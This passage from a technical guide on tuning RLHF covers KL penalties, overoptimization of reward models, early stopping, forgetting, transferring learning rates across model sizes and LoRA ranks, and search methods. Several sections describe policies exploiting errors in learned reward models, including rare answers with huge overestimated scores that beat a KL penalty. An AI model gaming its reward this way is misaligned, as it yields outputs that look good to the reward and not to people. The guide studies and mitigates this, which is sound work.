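Larger reward models lowered b and left a almost unchanged, so the gold score peaked at a higher value and a higher KL. More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, and four passes over the same data were no better than one. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one but peaked at almost the same KL.

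Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where its score stops tracking quality. Random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. If its score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, answers with higher scores would still be better on average, though by less than the scores suggest.

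### Early stopping as a setting

When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold reward model's score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL, with an effect similar to early stopping. It also raised the smaller proxy reward model's score at a given KL, but without measurably improving the gold score. If this were true in every setting, checkpoints from a single run without a penalty would show most of what a sweep over the penalty coefficient β could.

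"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that a KL penalty affected the gold reward model's score much as early stopping would. It cautions that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and its experiments mostly used PPO's defaults. InstructGPT's labelers gave poor ratings to models trained without the penalty. Both findings can hold if InstructGPT's runs without the penalty had gone past their peak, since stopping earlier might then have helped as much as a penalty.

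The advantage of reference resets over a constant β is harder to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' finding, because it suggests that the path the policy takes during training matters as well as its distance from the start. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used an 8-billion-parameter gold model in its summarization runs. For a 1-billion-parameter policy, it searched β from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets and from 0.03 to 0.08 without them. Copying a β from a pipeline with resets into one without them may therefore constrain the policy much more than intended.

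The gold score also rises and then falls in methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's win rates as the gold score. Gao and colleagues' curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL fit about as well as their curve. Both of these better-fitting curves favor stopping early. Under the quadratic in √KL, a policy at four times the best KL would have lost its entire gain, while one at a quarter of the best KL would have 75% of the maximum gain.

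The best stopping point also depends on the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of that number, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

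This result came from reweighting sampled answers and from best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without training a policy. PPO uses far more KL than best-of-N for the same gain, so the 2.3 nats figure isn't a usable KL limit for PPO. The result still suggests that a larger preference dataset is a weak reason for a much longer run.

### Estimating the reward and KL curve before training

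Each β has an ideal policy π*, given by the formula in the section on the KL coefficient. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived how much more reward that policy earns than the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta \left( \text{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi^*) \right)$$

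Rearranging the formula for π* gives r = β ln(π*/π_ref) + β ln Z. If we average this over the ideal policy's answers and subtract its average over the reference model's answers, Z cancels, leaving β times the sum of the two divergences.

Suppose the reference model's answers to a prompt have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of σ. Both divergences are then σ²/(2β²), and the gain is σ²/β, so a target divergence of K nats requires β = σ/√(2K). With σ = 1, a target of 10 nats gives β = 0.22, while β = 0.02 corresponds to 1,250 nats. Real scores would stop following a normal distribution long before the divergence got that large.

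Real scores need no such assumption. For each prompt, sample n answers from the reference model and score them with the reward model. The weight of answer i is its share of the total of exp(r/β), and the estimates are

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/\beta)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\beta)}, \qquad \text{gain} = \sum_i w_i s_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i, \qquad \text{KL} = \sum_i w_i \ln(n w_i)$$

The score s_i can come from the reward model or from a different judge, so the same samples can show where the two scores differ. Suppose the reward model gives four answers 0, 1, 2 and 3 points. A better judge gives them 0, 1, 2 and 1, because the reward model scores the last answer too high.

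| β | KL (nats) | Gain by the reward model | Gain by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 1.29 | 1.48 | 0.02 |

A sweep ranked by the reward model would choose β = 0.25, where the judge sees almost no improvement.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the estimated limit with 56 training runs. They used learned rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter model to give safe answers and a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. The table gives the largest gains within the KL range the estimate covers.

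| Task | Limit | Best-of-N | Best GRPO run | Best PPO run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 2.76 | 2.72 | 2.12 | 2.08 |
| Summaries | 0.387 | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.214 |

The best trained policies reached 55% to 77% of the limit. Best-of-N reached at least 98%, but it has to generate N answers for every one it returns.

In the safety runs with GRPO, β had little effect. At a learning rate of 5e-7 with 16 answers per prompt, the gain varied by only 0.07 as β went from 0.003 to 0.02, while two runs with identical listed settings differed by almost 0.2.

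All these gains were measured by the reward model that the policies were optimizing, so a policy closer to the limit is not necessarily better for people. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N used KL more efficiently than PPO, but PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

### Shortlisting β

The estimate can remove some values of β from a sweep before any training.

1. Sample 1,000 answers to each of about 200 prompts from the reference model and score them with the reward model. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' tests, 1,000 answers per prompt gave nearly the same curve as 10,000.
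2. Compute the gain and KL for five to ten values of β.
3. For each β, draw one answer per prompt, using the weights as probabilities, and have people or a stronger judge rate it. Five values of β take 1,000 ratings.
4. Discard values of β below the one with the best ratings. Train with that value and the next higher one.

With a sample of n answers, this method can't represent a KL above ln n, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 answers, and its estimates near that ceiling are unreliable. The reference model also rarely writes the strange text that a trained policy may discover, so the ratings can make a small β look safer than it is. But PPO typically needs more KL than the ideal policy for the same gain, so its rating may peak at a higher KL than estimated. For GRPO, it is better to carry over the KL at the best rating than β itself, because group normalization changes the effect of a given β.

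### Errors that a KL penalty can't contain

A KL penalty discourages the policy from writing answers that are unlikely under the reference model, but an enormous score for a rare answer can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the reference model writes a certain worthless answer once in a billion attempts, and the reward model overrates it by 10,000 points. A policy that writes it 1% of the time gains 100 points on average, even if its other answers don't improve. The KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.015 points.

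Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are not rare enough, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward at almost no KL while being no more useful than the starting model. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, lowering β keeps raising true quality in their theoretical model. Independence is doubtful in practice, because reward models tend to be wrong about particular kinds of answers.

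The two reward models examined appeared to have light tails. For one of them, a direct search for high-scoring token sequences found none scoring more than 1.9 points above the average. The best sequence was so unlikely that producing it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points. Both were small or medium reward models from 2024 or earlier, so a new one needs to be checked separately.

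Kwa and colleagues expect that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, true quality could stay near its starting level even if a controller holds KL at a target. A bounded reward removes this problem. Pass/fail rewards are already bounded, and you can cap a learned score, for example at the 99th percentile of the scores of the reference model's answers. Reading the highest-scoring answers before a sweep can also expose extreme errors.

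Averaging several reward models reduces errors that differ between them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that the loss from using an imperfect reward shrinks with the square root of the number of models, provided their errors cancel on average. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the models share. For example, if labelers only compared helpful answers with each other and refusals with each other, the data wouldn't show whether a refusal should score higher than an answer, and every model could get this wrong.

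### Mixing in pretraining text

A policy can please labelers and still lose abilities that the reward doesn't test, a loss known as the alignment tax. After PPO, OpenAI's InstructGPT models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI reduced the damage by adding ordinary pretraining text to the objective:

$$J_{\text{mix}}(\theta) = J_{\text{RLHF}}(\theta) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pre}}}[\ln \pi_\theta(x)]$$

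D_pre is the pretraining data, and γ sets the weight of predicting it correctly. OpenAI used γ = 27.8 and eight pretraining examples for every rollout. In its sweep, some values of γ reversed the drop in scores on two reading tests with little effect on the reward. Raising β instead did not fully restore the scores, even at β = 2 (a hundred times the usual value), and the reward fell considerably.

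Mixing in old data has different effects in supervised and reinforcement learning, according to the theory in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*. In supervised training, if a fraction λ of the examples are old, the best model keeps a share λ of the old behaviour. In reinforcement learning towards a target that already includes the old behaviour, old examples don't change the best policy and only help compensate for the limited size of each batch. OpenAI's pretraining term is a supervised loss, so its weight γ changes which policy is best and needs separate tuning.

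### Averaging weights after training

Pretraining data is often unavailable, and a small sample may not be enough. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared remedies for lost abilities on a 3-billion-parameter model with a learned reward in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. In their main runs, they repeatedly fine-tuned the model on its highest-scoring answers instead of using PPO. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension fell steadily, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. Testing only one ability early in the run can therefore miss the loss.

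Lin and colleagues tried early stopping, penalties on weight changes, LoRA, distillation from the starting model and averaging the weights from before and after RLHF. Every method preserved some abilities but lowered reward. Across the settings they tried, averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. It also beat replaying pretraining text on two of three groups of tests, even when replay used up to four times as much text as there was RLHF data. They suggest replay did worse because the text covered too little of the pretraining data, about 0.01%.

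Averaging is also easy to tune, since each new ratio requires only an evaluation. Lin and colleagues recommend a ratio of 0.2 and find that it doesn't hurt alignment. In their formula, however, the ratio is the share of the RLHF-trained weights, so the average would consist mostly of the starting model, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. It is therefore safer to test shares of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 than to copy the number.

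### Does KL predict forgetting?

If KL predicted lost abilities, a tuner could limit them by monitoring KL, which most pipelines already log. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models with different settings, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. GRPO caused much less forgetting at the same performance on the new task, but both methods followed roughly the same curve of forgetting against KL on that task. KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models.

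They average KL over the starting model's distribution, while RLHF software usually averages it over the policy's own answers, so a threshold from one measure can't be reused for the other.

Even if KL is linked to forgetting, a KL penalty may not prevent it. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO on verifiable rewards with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0). The balance between skills gained and lost was similar, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They attribute GRPO's low forgetting to training on the policy's own answers.

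Other studies found a weaker link between drift and forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) taught models new facts and found that more KL went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each comparison had only six data points. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of drift and found two models that had moved equally far but kept 83% and 95% of their earlier performance.

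Part of the disagreement may come from where KL is measured. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on forgetting that depends on KL measured on the old policy's answers to the old task, while training logs report KL on the new task. A policy could therefore change little on training prompts but a lot on an old task such as translation. None of these studies trained on human preferences, so KL is useful as a warning in RLHF but can't replace ability tests.

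### Choosing the run and the checkpoint

1. Before the sweep, set aside prompts for comparing checkpoints, different prompts for the final human comparison, and a set of ability tests. Include tasks far from the training prompts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends adversarial prompts and safety tests. Decide in advance how large a drop in ability is acceptable.
2. Choose a judge built on a different base model and different preference data from the reward model. Check it against a few hundred human comparisons, including some of answers from a trained policy. With a verifiable reward, use held-out problems and read a sample of the answers that pass.
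3. Save checkpoints at equal steps in √KL, such as 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 nats. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps in Gao and colleagues' runs, so evenly spaced training steps give a similar result.
4. For each run, plot the reward model's score, the judge's score and the ability average against KL, and compare settings at the same KL. If two settings have the same judge curve, the choice between them can depend on speed and stability.
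5. Stop a run when the judge's score has been more than two standard errors below its best at two checkpoints in a row, or when abilities fall below the agreed limit. Among checkpoints that meet the ability limit, keep the one with the lowest KL whose judge score is within one standard error of the best.
6. If no good checkpoint meets the ability limit, average the best one with the starting model at several ratios and repeat both evaluations. If that lowers quality too much and pretraining text is available, add it to the next run.
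7. Have people compare the two best candidates on the unused prompts. Detecting a true preference of 60% over 50% takes about 200 comparisons, and detecting 55% takes about 800. If people prefer the candidate that the judge ranked lower, check the judge before using it in another sweep.

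## Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Few teams can run a full sweep on the largest model they plan to train. The natural shortcut is to tune a small model and reuse its settings on the large one. Pretraining has a well-developed method for this, but RLHF does not. RLHF does have tested rules for smaller changes, such as training more layers of the same model.

### Why pretraining's method does not apply

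With maximal update parametrization, or μP, a pretraining team can tune the learning rate on a narrow model and use it on a wide one. The width n is the number of values a layer passes on for each token. A unit in a hidden layer adds up n weighted inputs, and Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η. If these changes all push the sum in the same direction, the unit's output changes by about ηn, so doubling the width doubles the effect of the same rate. μP therefore makes the hidden layers' rate proportional to 1/n. The embedding layer only looks up a vector for each token, so its rate stays constant. μP also sets how the spread of the random starting weights changes with width.

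The theory behind μP assumes that the number of training steps is small compared with the width n and that updates line up fully with their inputs. Neither assumption holds in real runs, but μP works well anyway. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) tested all 16 combinations of the four changes that separate μP from a standard setup with a 1/n learning rate in every layer. Almost all of the benefit came from the embedding layer's higher learning rate.

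μP needs a narrower model that starts from weights of a known size. A pretrained checkpoint has a fixed width, and its weights have whatever scale pretraining left them with. A smaller model from the same family is not a narrow copy of the large one, because it went through its own pretraining and often has fewer layers as well.

The smaller model is also worse at the task, which matters more in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. Suppose it solves a typical problem 10% of the time and the larger model solves it 50% of the time. With a pass-or-fail reward and 8 answers per prompt, 57% of the small model's groups contain both right and wrong answers, compared with 99% of the large model's. The same batch size therefore gives the small model much less signal.

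There is little direct evidence on how the best learning rate changes with model size. In Zhao and colleagues' GRPO sweeps with verifiable rewards, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B had the same best AdamW learning rate, but the larger model is only a little more than twice the size of the smaller one.

### What published pipelines changed with size

The table lists settings that pipelines changed for their larger models. Learning rates are in millionths. InstructGPT and Llama 2 used learned rewards in PPO. *WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to operate web pages and used a program to check whether each task succeeded.

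| Pipeline and stage | Setting | Smaller models | Larger models | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning | learning rate | 9.65 (1.3B, 6B) | 5.03 (175B) | sweep |
| InstructGPT, supervised model that PPO started from | learning rate | 5 (1.3B); 10.4 (6B) | 2.45 (175B) | sweep |
| InstructGPT, PPO policy | learning rates tested | 2.55 to 25.5 | 2.55 and 3.74 | sweep |
| InstructGPT, PPO value model | learning rate | 9 | 5 | chosen |
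| Llama 2, PPO | β | 0.01 (7B, 13B) | 0.005 (34B, 70B) | chosen |
| *WARC-Bench*, PPO | policy learning rate | 5 (7B) | 2 (72B) | chosen |
| *WARC-Bench*, PPO | value-model learning rate | 10 | 5 | chosen |
| *WARC-Bench*, PPO | β | 0.10 | 0.03 | chosen |
| *WARC-Bench*, PPO | clip range ε | 0.20 | 0.15 | chosen |
| *WARC-Bench*, PPO | updates per round | 4 | 3 | chosen |

InstructGPT's learning rates of 5, 10.4 and 2.45 millionths are for the supervised training before PPO, not for PPO itself. They don't fall steadily with model size, since the 6-billion-parameter model had the highest.

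The drop at 175 billion parameters may have more to do with batch size than with model size. In both supervised stages, OpenAI used 32 examples per batch for the two smaller models and 8 for the largest. For a batch a quarter of the size, the square-root rule halves the learning rate. In the first stage, that would lower it from 9.65 to 4.8 millionths, close to the 5.03 that OpenAI found in its sweep. In the second stage, it would lower the 1.3-billion-parameter model's rate from 5 to 2.5, close to the 2.45 found in the sweep, but it would lower the 6-billion-parameter model's rate from 10.4 to only 5.2, which is a poor match. The value model had 6 billion parameters in every PPO run, so its size can't explain why OpenAI lowered the value model's learning rate for the largest policy.

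OpenAI kept most other PPO settings, including β, the clip range and the batch size, the same at all three model sizes. A single weight on the pretraining text also seemed to work well from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters.

Meta halved β for its larger Llama 2 models without publishing a comparison. The results of *Unpacking DPO and PPO* suggest that the quality of the reward model may matter more here than the size of the policy.

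Srivastava and colleagues changed all five settings at once. They say they empirically validated both configurations for stability and convergence, but show no runs with other values. PPO raised success on development tasks from 66.5% to 72.1% at 7 billion parameters and from 75.9% to 84.3% at 72 billion. Both configurations worked, but the larger model might have done as well with the smaller one's settings.

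Their offline experiments, which trained on trajectories from stronger models, used the same learning rates at both sizes, 1 millionth for the policy and 10 millionths for the value model. This is a reason to doubt that the larger model needed a lower learning rate. They again lowered β for the larger model, from 0.01 to 0.001. Both Meta and Srivastava and colleagues chose a smaller β for larger models, by factors of 2 to 10, but neither group tested whether it helped.

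### Tuning the last block of the same model

One alternative to tuning on a smaller model is to tune on part of the large one. A language model is a stack of transformer blocks, usually between 16 and 80. In TipSweep, Chen and colleagues train only the last block at several learning rates, pick the best rate and rescale it for training all the blocks. Both stages use the same checkpoint, so the model's width doesn't change.

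The correct rescaling depends on how the software stores the weights. Suppose k blocks are trainable and each contributes about the same amount d to the reduction in loss at each step. The total reduction is roughly

$$\eta \, k \, d \, \phi(\eta)$$

where φ(η) is the share of the intended reduction that survives rounding. The argument assumes that the best learning rate produces about the same total reduction for every k, and measurements during training supported this. With FP32 master weights, rounding removes almost nothing, so φ is 1 and η must shrink in proportion to 1/k. If the software applies updates directly to BF16 weights, it loses many small ones, and the share that survives grows in proportion to η. The reduction is then proportional to kη², so η only has to shrink in proportion to 1/√k:

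$$\eta_k = \frac{\eta_1}{k} \;\; \text{(FP32 master weights)}, \qquad \eta_k = \frac{\eta_1}{\sqrt{k}} \;\; \text{(direct BF16 updates)}$$

DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B has 32 blocks. In supervised fine-tuning with FP32 master weights, the best learning rate for the last block alone was 2⁻¹² (2.4e-4). Dividing by 32 gives 2⁻¹⁷ (7.6e-6) for the whole model. With direct BF16 updates, the best rate for the last block was 2⁻¹¹·⁵ (3.5e-4), and dividing by √32 (about 5.7) gives 2⁻¹⁴ (6.1e-5) for the whole model. Applying the BF16 rule to a run with FP32 master weights would make the rate 5.7 times too high. Many runs compute in BF16 but accumulate updates in FP32, so they need the 1/k rule.

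Trained at the transferred rates, the model solved 64.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, with either format, up from 47.6% before training. A published model trained on the same data with a different recipe solved 66.5%, so the transferred rates were at least competitive.

The savings are large when the training data is fixed, because all trials can share the frozen blocks' outputs. For 16 learning rates on Llama-2-7B, this cuts total operations about eightfold, including the final full run. With DeepSeek-Coder on one H200, the search was about 3 times faster for 5 rates and 10 times faster for 20, because each extra rate added only about three minutes. A version that stores the outputs on disk can run the search on a consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory. It needed 337 GB of disk space, and with 5 rates it saved no GPU-hours overall, but about 80% of the hours it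 used were on the cheaper card.

### TipSweep in on-policy training

Chen and colleagues also tested the rules with GRPO and a verifiable reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 blocks, on school arithmetic for 100 updates, each using 128 prompts with 16 answers per prompt. The best learning rate fell roughly with k to the power −0.80 for FP32 master weights and −0.57 for direct BF16 updates, while the rules predict −1 and −0.5. From 1 to 32 blocks, the fitted FP32 trend lowers the rate 16-fold and the FP32 rule lowers it 32-fold, so the rule would set the rate at 32 blocks to about half the fitted value. The BF16 rule would set it about 27% above the fitted value.

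Part of the mismatch is probably noise, because the FP32 reward curves were nearly flat around their best rates. The evidence comes from a single on-policy task with one model, so the rule is good enough to centre a small search but not to replace it.

Most of the savings disappear in on-policy training, where trials can't share rollouts and each one has to run the frozen blocks again. Skipping their backward pass reduces the operations in the training step by a factor of less than 3, and sampling still needs the whole model. By the earlier counts, GRPO without a KL penalty takes 8N operations per token, and training only the last of 32 blocks lowers this to about 4.1N. Run time falls by a smaller fraction. If generation takes 70% of the time and training takes 30%, making training 2.8 times as fast shortens the run by only about 19%.

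TipSweep has not been tested with a learned reward model. The sweeps on preference data used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers without a reward model or sampling. The selection rule from the GRPO test would also need to change, because choosing the rate with the highest final training reward is unsafe when the reward is learned.

### Moving between LoRA and full training

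Tuning LoRA adapters needs less memory than tuning the full weights, which makes them another possible stand-in for a full run. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

$$W + \alpha B A$$

and trains only A and B. If W is n × n, then A is r × n and B is n × r, where r is the rank, usually far smaller than n. One of the two starts with random values and the other with zeros, so the adapter has no effect at first.

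In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026), Chen, Villar and Hayou derived how the best learning rate depends on the LoRA rank.

| Random matrix at the start | Multiplier α | Best rate when the rank quadruples | Compared with full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | constant | halves | no direct match |
| A | 1/r | unchanged | higher |
| B | 1 | unchanged | about the same |

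The last row matches full training because the first updates change the layer's output by a similar amount. When B starts random and A starts at zero, learning happens mainly through A, and an update changes the output by an amount proportional to ηn. An update to the full matrix also changes it by an amount of order ηn, and neither change depends on the rank.

A common software library computes α by dividing its `lora_alpha` setting by the rank. If `lora_alpha` is the same for every rank, α is proportional to 1/rank, as in the second row, and the learning rate can stay the same. If `lora_alpha` is set to the rank or twice the rank, α is constant, and the learning rate has to fall as the rank grows when A is the random matrix.

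Chen and colleagues checked these rules with GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 256 and arithmetic problems whose answers were checked automatically. The best learning rates followed the predicted patterns, and when B was initialized randomly, they matched the best rate for full training, about 3.8e-6. The test used only 500 training problems and 50 test problems, and it tried rates a factor of 2 apart, so it could easily miss a 40% difference in the best rate.

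At four times the best learning rate, the reward fell to nearly zero, both in full training and with a rank-256 adapter. The policy kept writing repetitive answers up to the length limit, so each step took three to five times as long. At eight times the best rate, answers from the model with the adapter shrank to about two tokens.

The usual LoRA setup initializes A randomly, so its best learning rate has to be converted before full training. Thinking Machines suggests dividing it by about ten. In the theory behind the table, the LoRA rate with α = 1/r is proportional to 1/√width, while the full-training rate is proportional to 1/width. The ratio of the LoRA rate to the full-training rate therefore doubles when the width quadruples, so a fixed factor of ten can't be right for every model.

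Thinking Machines also published a formula for the LoRA learning rate at different model widths:

$$\eta = M \left( \frac{2000}{n} \right)^{p_{\text{model}} + p_{\text{LoRA}}}$$

Here M is a constant, and the exponent has one part for the model and one for LoRA. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, say their results corroborate the formula, but their test is too weak. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with verifiable rewards at two rates, 1e-5 and 5e-6, and report an average of 42.3% on six mathematics tests for both. The 1e-5 row may be a copying error, because all its figures are identical to those for a different LoRA variant elsewhere in the paper. Using the main LoRA run at 1e-5 instead, which averages 42.5%, doesn't change the conclusion. Two equal scores don't show which rate is best, nor can a comparison at one width test how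 the rate should change with width.

Yin and colleagues also found lower accuracy at rank 1 (40.5%, no better than before training) than at rank 16 (43.9%). In the arithmetic runs described above, where each rank had its own best learning rate, the best rewards were similar across ranks. The harder problems may need more capacity, but a learning rate that didn't suit rank 1 could explain some of the difference.

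The results at two model sizes suggest that the best method for a small model may not be the best for a larger one. At 1.5 billion parameters, a LoRA variant called DoRA, which trains the length and direction of the weights separately, beat standard LoRA by 4.1 points. At 7 billion, it led by only 0.2. Another variant, MiSS, went from 0.9 points ahead of standard LoRA to 1.4 behind. The larger model's runs also used smaller batches and more updates, so size may not be the only cause.

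### From a dense model to a mixture of experts

Khatri and colleagues chose the parts of their ScaleRL recipe mostly with an 8-billion-parameter dense model, in which every token uses all the weights. The recipe also worked on a larger mixture-of-experts model labelled 17B×16, in which a router chooses among 16 expert networks and each token uses about 17 billion parameters. Both models were trained on mathematics with verifiable rewards. This is good evidence that the recipe's loss and precision fix aren't specific to one small model, but it doesn't show that the smaller model's learning rate or batch size was best for the larger one.

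GSPO did not transfer as well, since restarts let it recover on the dense model but not on the mixture of experts. A method that needs occasional restarts on a small model is therefore a risky choice for a large run, even if its final scores are just as good. Mixture-of-experts models can also become unstable in a way that dense models can't, because a tiny numerical difference between the generation and training software can send a token to a different expert and sharply change its probability.

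### What to reuse, rescale and test again

| Setting | At the target size | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and numerical precision | reuse | moderate: ScaleRL worked on a dense model and a mixture of experts |
| Clip range | reuse | weak: InstructGPT kept 0.2 from 1.3B to 175B without comparing values |
| Weight on pretraining text | reuse, then check abilities | moderate: one value worked at three sizes |
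| Learning rate, more trainable blocks | multiply by 1/k or 1/√k | good for supervised training, one on-policy test |
| Learning rate, different LoRA rank | follow the rule for the starting matrix and multiplier | good for supervised training, one small on-policy test |
| Learning rate, larger checkpoint | test again | weak: the best AdamW rate was the same for two Qwen3 sizes |
| KL coefficient β | test again, including a smaller value | weak: pipelines lowered it without comparisons |
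| Group size and length limit | measure success rates and answer lengths first | indirect: both depend on what the model can already do |

Before the first run at the target size, it helps to sample the larger model's responses to a few hundred prompts. If it already solves most of them, harder prompts will help more than any change to the settings.

A reasonable test for the learning rate is to try the small model's best value, half of it and a quarter of it, each for a quarter of the planned run. This takes three quarters of the compute of one full run. The other two rates are lower than the small model's best because setting the rate too high does more harm than setting it too low. In pretraining, Kalra and Barkeshli found that the loss rises sharply above the best rate and only gradually below it, and in Chen and colleagues' sweeps the rise above the best rate became steeper as more blocks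 were trainable. If the highest of the three rates is clearly the best and stays stable, a rate twice as high is worth testing before the full run.

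## Ordering the search and judging claims that one method beats another

Even with sensible starting values, few teams can test many combinations of settings, so they have to decide which settings to tune together. That choice depends on which ones interact. Two settings interact when the best value of one depends on the value of the other.

### Settings that interact

| Settings | Interaction | How to handle it |
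|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, batch size | larger batches allow higher rates | scale the rate with the square root of the batch |
| Learning rate, schedule | decay makes a higher peak rate usable | choose the schedule first |
| Clip range, updates per round | with one update on fresh rollouts, clipping does nothing | fix the number of updates first |
| β, reward scale | doubling the scores halves the penalty's weight | rescale scores to a standard deviation of 1 |
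| β, run length | a short run may end before β has much effect | test β at full length |

Tuning one setting at a time can miss the best combination. Suppose four combinations would get these scores:

| | 512 rollouts per update | 2,048 rollouts per update |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 1e-6 | 70 | 69 |
| Learning rate 2e-6 | 68 | 73 |

Tuning the learning rate and batch size one at a time can miss the best combination. In this example, the starting settings score 70. Raising only the learning rate gives 68 and enlarging only the batch gives 69, so the starting settings look best, but changing both gives 73. Scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size avoids this problem, because quadrupling the batch then also doubles the learning rate.

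Run length can also reverse a result. In *From Evaluation to Optimisation*, Adnan, Srun and Kuhn (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to name security weaknesses in code. A program computed the reward from the distance between the predicted and true weakness in a standard classification. The table gives the total penalty on their test set, where lower is better.

| Group size | β | After 2 epochs | After 4 epochs |
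|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.04 | 614 | 610 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 584 | 571 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 570 | 708 |
| 16 | 0.02 | 546 | 642 |

After two epochs (passes through the training data), group size and β hardly interact. The lower β cuts the penalty by 30 and the larger group cuts it by 44. Together they cut it by 68, close to the sum of 74. After four epochs, the larger group makes the result worse by 71 to 99. Each row comes from a single training run, but that reversal is large compared with the standard deviation of 26 between repeated evaluations of the best model.

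### Grid, random and Bayesian search

A grid of 16 trials over two settings tests only four values of each, while 16 random combinations test 16 values of each, which helps when one setting matters much more than the other. With 20 random trials, there is a 64% chance that at least one lands in the best 5% of the search space. Bayesian search uses the results so far to predict which untried combination is most promising.

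Chen and colleagues studied hyperparameter search for GRPO using verifiable rewards, giving each search method 48 hours to tune six settings. The scores are averages over four tests, and the trial counts are estimates based on average trial times on school arithmetic.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Trials in 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library defaults | 58.6 | 75.9 | none |
| Random search | 64.8 | 77.6 | 5 to 9 |
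| BOHB (Bayesian, with short trials) | 71.8 | 78.1 | 22 to 27 |
| Bayesian, with trials on a small model | 73.0 | 79.7 | about 80 |

The methods that scored higher also ran more trials, so using less compute per trial may explain as much of the gain as choosing better settings to try. The ranking also doesn't hold on every test. On school arithmetic, BOHB's settings for the Qwen model scored 81.7, below both the defaults (83.5) and random search (85.0). The dataset descriptions list training and test problems but no validation set. If the searches used the test problems to choose settings, all their scores are somewhat too high.

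Five random configurations ranked in the same order on the small model as on the 7-billion-parameter model, except for one neighbouring pair. However, some learning rates above 5e-6 that looked good on the small model hurt the large one.

### Population-based training

Population-based training runs several models at once and changes their settings during training. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained groups of eight models with verifiable rewards. Models in the bottom quarter on validation problems could be changed. If one was slightly behind the leader, the system randomly changed some of its settings. If it was far behind, the system also copied a leading model's weights into it.

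The table shows accuracy on logic puzzles when starting from well-tuned hyperparameters and from poor ones. The poor starting settings used a higher learning rate, a wider clip range, more passes over each batch and smaller minibatches.

| Start | Method | Average of 8 models | Model with the best validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | independent runs | 75.4 | 78.0 |
| Tuned | copying only | 77.7 | 77.8 |
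| Tuned | copying and changing settings | 77.6 | 78.1 |
| Poor | independent runs | 40.9 | 45.9 |
| Poor | copying only | 70.1 | 70.5 |
| Poor | copying and changing settings | 76.4 | 76.7 |

Someone who has good settings and needs only one model would do about as well on this task by doing eight independent runs and keeping the one with the best validation score. When the runs started from poor settings, copying alone produced 82% of the average gain, so most of the benefit came from replacing failing models rather than finding better settings. The comparison also overstates the method's advantage, since a person would probably have stopped the failing independent runs and changed their settings.

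With a learned reward, a separate judge would have to rank the population, just as it should rank the runs in a sweep.

### AI agents that tune

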